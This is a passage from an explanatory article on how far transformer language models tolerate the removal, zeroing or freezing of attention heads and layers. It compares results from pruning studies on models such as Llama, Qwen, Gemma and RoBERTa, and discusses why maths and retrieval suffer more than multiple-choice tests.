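| School maths (GSM8K) | 39.2, 26.3 | 49.1, 44.5 | 86.1, 31.7 |
| Combining facts from long texts (HotpotQA) | 7.1, 4.8 | 10.8, 9.3 | 12.8, 8.4 |
| Summaries of long reports (GovReport) | 27.0, 14.0 | 30.2, 23.7 | 30.0, 23.5 |
| Perplexity | 10.2, 11.3 | 7.7, 11.2 | 17.3, 19.9 |

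Multiple-choice scores hardly change, but Qwen3-4B loses 54 points in school maths. The damage varies between models, and Gemma-3-12B keeps 93 percent of its maths accuracy. One likely reason that maths scores fall more than multiple-choice scores is that the study measured sink weights on MMLU questions, at the start of the model's answer. A head that is inactive at that point may be active in the middle of a calculation.

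Choosing heads by sink weight preserved multiple-choice accuracy better than two standard methods, one based on the size of the heads' weights and the other on both weights and activations. The study didn't compare this method with choosing heads by output length, which worked best in the experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, or with choosing them at random.

Removing many heads at once can lower accuracy substantially even if removing any one of them has little visible effect. Removing a quarter of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 256, lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.3 to 52.4 percent. If each head contributed equally to this drop, removing one would lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, or about seven of MMLU's 14,042 questions. A test that removes one head at a time could easily miss an effect that small.

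Heads may also compensate for one another's removal. Suppose two heads copy the same name from earlier in the text. Removing either one changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary, but removing both stops the copying.

### Removing the sink but keeping the head

Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero instead of deleting heads. This did no harm in heads with a strong sink, but doing it in every head lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by 25 points.

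The losses were concentrated in a few tests. Accuracy also fell from 75.0 to 61.0 percent on completing everyday scenarios and from 86.7 to 76.5 percent on answering yes-or-no questions. It stayed at 87.6 percent on school maths and fell by only about one point on coding. In contrast, removing sink heads from Qwen3-4B caused large losses in maths and coding but almost none on multiple-choice tests. Fu and colleagues do not explain why accuracy fell on some tests and not others.

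Zeroing a head can hurt performance even when the head's output carries no information. Suppose a head adds the same vector to every token of every text. Later layers were trained with that vector present, so deleting it gives them inputs they have never received, whereas replacing the head's output with its average would change nothing. Once a massive activation has formed, the first token's value is nearly constant, so much of the loss in Qwen3-8B may come from removing a constant.

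Another way to remove a sink is to move its attention to other tokens. In Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* took a head's attention weight on sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. At both layers tested, 0 and 8, making heads average nearby text in this way did more harm than zeroing them, as both the gating and over-mixing explanations would predict.

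### Freezing patterns at their average

A head with a fixed pattern can still pass on useful information, because the value vectors change with the text. To measure how much a model depends on changes in the pattern itself, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced each head's attention matrix with its average over a set of texts:

$$C = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} A(x)$$

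Here $D$ is the set of texts and $A(x)$ is the head's pattern on text $x$. Each head then mixes tokens the same way for every text. The experiment used two sizes each of the bidirectional models BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Hassid and colleagues kept the models' weights fixed and trained a small classifier on their outputs for each of six language tasks.

Freezing every head lowered scores by 8 percent on average, relative to the same models with ordinary attention, and never by more than 20 percent. Freezing half of them had little or no effect. To choose that half, Hassid and colleagues temporarily gave each head a blend of its two patterns,

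$$B(x) = \lambda A(x) + (1-\lambda)\,C$$

and trained $\lambda$ along with the classifier. They then froze the heads with the lowest $\lambda$.

Models with higher original scores lost more when all heads were frozen. This suggests that better models make more use of content-dependent attention, but the trend is based on six models that differ in training as well as size.

Comparing frozen heads with removed heads is more informative. The table shows the smaller RoBERTa model's scores, where 1 is perfect.

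| Task | Original | Frozen at average | Each token attends to itself | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

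The score for finding names barely drops when the patterns are frozen but falls from 0.92 to 0.57 when the heads are removed. In about 90 percent of the frozen patterns, tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. Much of these heads' contribution therefore comes from fixed attention to nearby words, which is useful even though it is trivial by the definition used here. Attending only to the current token is no better than removing the head, probably because the residual stream already carries that token's information.

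The 8 percent average is partly due to easy tests. The model recognises paraphrases fairly well with no attention, and the classifier can make up for some of the damage because it takes input from every layer. The score for judging grammar, which depends more on how words relate, falls by a third.

The closest experiments on decoder-only models used slightly different interventions. Adler and colleagues replaced head outputs in Pythia models with predictions from token types, which discards word order, and the larger models lost most of their advantage over the smaller ones. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* redistributed only the attention given to the sink token.

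Freezing average patterns would be a harsh test for sink heads, because it would also stop them from switching on and off. In a text with one apostrophe per hundred tokens, the average pattern of Gemma 7B's apostrophe head would give BOS 99 percent of the weight and the previous token 1 percent. Freezing this pattern would barely change the head's attention at 99 of the hundred tokens, but at the token after the apostrophe, the head would pass on only a hundredth of the apostrophe's value.

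### Removing attention from whole layers

Models can also lose all the heads in a layer while keeping its feed-forward network. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, ranked attention layers by how much they change the residual stream:

$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y)$$

Here $X$ is the stream before a layer's attention output is added, and $Y$ is the stream afterwards. If the output is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, $S$ is only 0.005. The researchers removed the layers with the lowest $S$, without retraining. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and average accuracy over four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU.

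| Attention layers removed | Share of layers | Average (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B (32 layers)** | | | |
| 0 | 0% | 67.6 | 65.5 |
| 8 | 25% | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| 12 | 38% | 65.8 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 50% | 55.4 | 38.2 |
| 20 | 63% | 38.6 | 23.0 |
| **Llama-3-70B (80 layers)** | | | |
| 0 | 0% | 75.1 | 78.7 |
| 32 | 40% | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| 40 | 50% | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| 48 | 60% | 71.0 | 73.9 |

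Removing all 256 heads in eight layers of Llama-3-8B, a quarter of the model's total, lowered its MMLU score by 0.4 points. Removing a quarter of the heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, chosen by sink weight, lowered the score by 12.9 points. The two studies used slightly different models and test settings, but the difference is large enough to suggest that sink weight is a poor guide to which heads can be removed, and that the 12 percent average found by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues is a conservative estimate.

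The 70B model can lose a greater share of its attention layers than the 8B model for the same drop in average score. Removing half of them lowers the average by 12.2 points in the 8B model but by 1.8 in the 70B model. The 70B model still needs more attention layers in total, with 40 required to stay within 1.8 points of its original average, compared with 20 for the 8B model.

The effect of size is much weaker in Llama 2. Across eight tests, removing half the attention layers lowered the 13B model's score by 3.3 points and the 70B model's by 2.4. The sharp contrast in Llama 3 may reflect training as well as size, since the 8B model was trained on far more text per parameter.

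Other studies of models this size found similar tolerance. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) removed a third of the attention layers from Llama-2-13B, and average performance fell by 1.8 percent. In *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B kept over 95 percent of its performance without 12 of its 32 attention layers.

But when *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed attention from the 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers with the highest average sink weight, accuracy fell almost to chance.

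Removing feed-forward networks hurts performance more than removing attention layers. Llama-2-70B's average score was 73.9 percent with all layers in place, 73.8 without 16 attention layers, and 65.9 without 16 feed-forward networks. *ShortGPT* (2024) found a similar contrast within the last layer of Llama-2-7B. Perplexity rose from 7.60 to 7.65 without that layer's attention and to 12.35 without its feed-forward network.

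How much performance drops depends on which layers researchers remove. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing four feed-forward networks from Mistral-7B cut its MMLU accuracy from over 60 to under 30 percent. When He and colleagues removed four from the same model, accuracy fell only from 62.5 to 61.7 percent.

He and colleagues mostly removed deep attention layers, where sinks are also common, but sinks can't fully explain the redundancy. In the 2026 version of the study, He et al. report redundant attention layers even in randomly initialised models, which have not yet learned any sinks. Low scores also persisted through the training of MAP-Neo-7B, a model with published checkpoints. Some of the redundancy seems to come from the architecture, in which an attention layer's output is small compared with the residual stream it is added to.

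### Removing deep layers entirely

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed consecutive layers, including their feed-forward networks. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the final token's vector before and after it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert x^{(\ell+n)} \rVert}\right)$$

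They removed the block with the smallest distance, then briefly fine-tuned the model on 164 or 328 million tokens to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side. The smallest distances were mostly in the deeper layers, but the final layer changed the vector a lot and had to be kept.

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, about 35 percent in Mistral-7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models. Larger and deeper models were generally more robust. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have trained on more text relative to their size, leaving fewer redundant parameters, or that deep models may have more layers to spare.

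*Garbage Attention* found the same advantage for larger Gemma 3 models. Removing a quarter of the layers raised perplexity from 10.2 to 64.0 in the 12B model and from 7.5 to 22.4 in the 27B model. The paper chose which layers to remove by average sink weight, which wasn't always the best method. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a quarter of the layers from the top down left average accuracy at 42.6 percent, compared with 39.0 percent when layers were chosen by sink weight.

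The brief fine-tuning helps show whether performance drops because a computation is missing or because the rest of the model receives an unfamiliar state. Without fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary text jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Fine-tuning made the loss rise slowly and steadily through that point instead, so much of the damage to next-token prediction was repairable, but MMLU accuracy still collapsed.

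Some studies of intact models also suggest that deep layers do limited work. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model do not build on intermediate results from earlier layers, even for harder inputs. It also found that layers in models of different depths correspond best at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters all underuse their depth. These results fit Inheritune's success with half-depth GPT-2 models, but they concern whole layers and can't show how much of the redundancy is in attention.

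### Tasks that need the removed attention

Multiple-choice tests can hide damage because the model only has to rank a few answers, usually in a single pass. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers lowered scores on school maths and on HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenarios, even while MMLU accuracy held steady. The feed-forward networks probably account for most of the harm on HellaSwag. In Llama-2-70B, He and colleagues measured HellaSwag accuracy of 87.1 percent with the model intact, 84.6 percent without four whole layers and 87.2 percent without 32 attention layers.

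Maths depends more directly on attention. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in the top layers but kept the feed-forward networks. The models sometimes did surprisingly well on questions about capital cities, reading comprehension and news articles, but they fell to chance on maths exercises in every case. The study suggests that every token matters in a maths exercise, so the model has to keep gathering information through the top layers.

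Written solutions also give errors more chances to accumulate. A model that gets each token right 99.9 percent of the time finishes 90 percent of 100-token solutions without a mistake. At 99 percent per token, it finishes 37 percent without a mistake. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left generation out of their experiments because wrongly zeroing one head can spoil everything the model writes afterwards.

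The same attention layers can be redundant for one use and essential for another. When He and colleagues removed eight of Mistral-7B's 32 attention layers, its performance fell by 0.5 points. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B adapted for document search that represents a whole document by its last token's vector. Removing some of its attention layers left E5-Mistral unable to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, while removing some of its feed-forward networks largely preserved this ability. Search models that average the vectors of all tokens were more robust to losing attention layers, presumably because they don't need attention to gather information from the whole document at one position.
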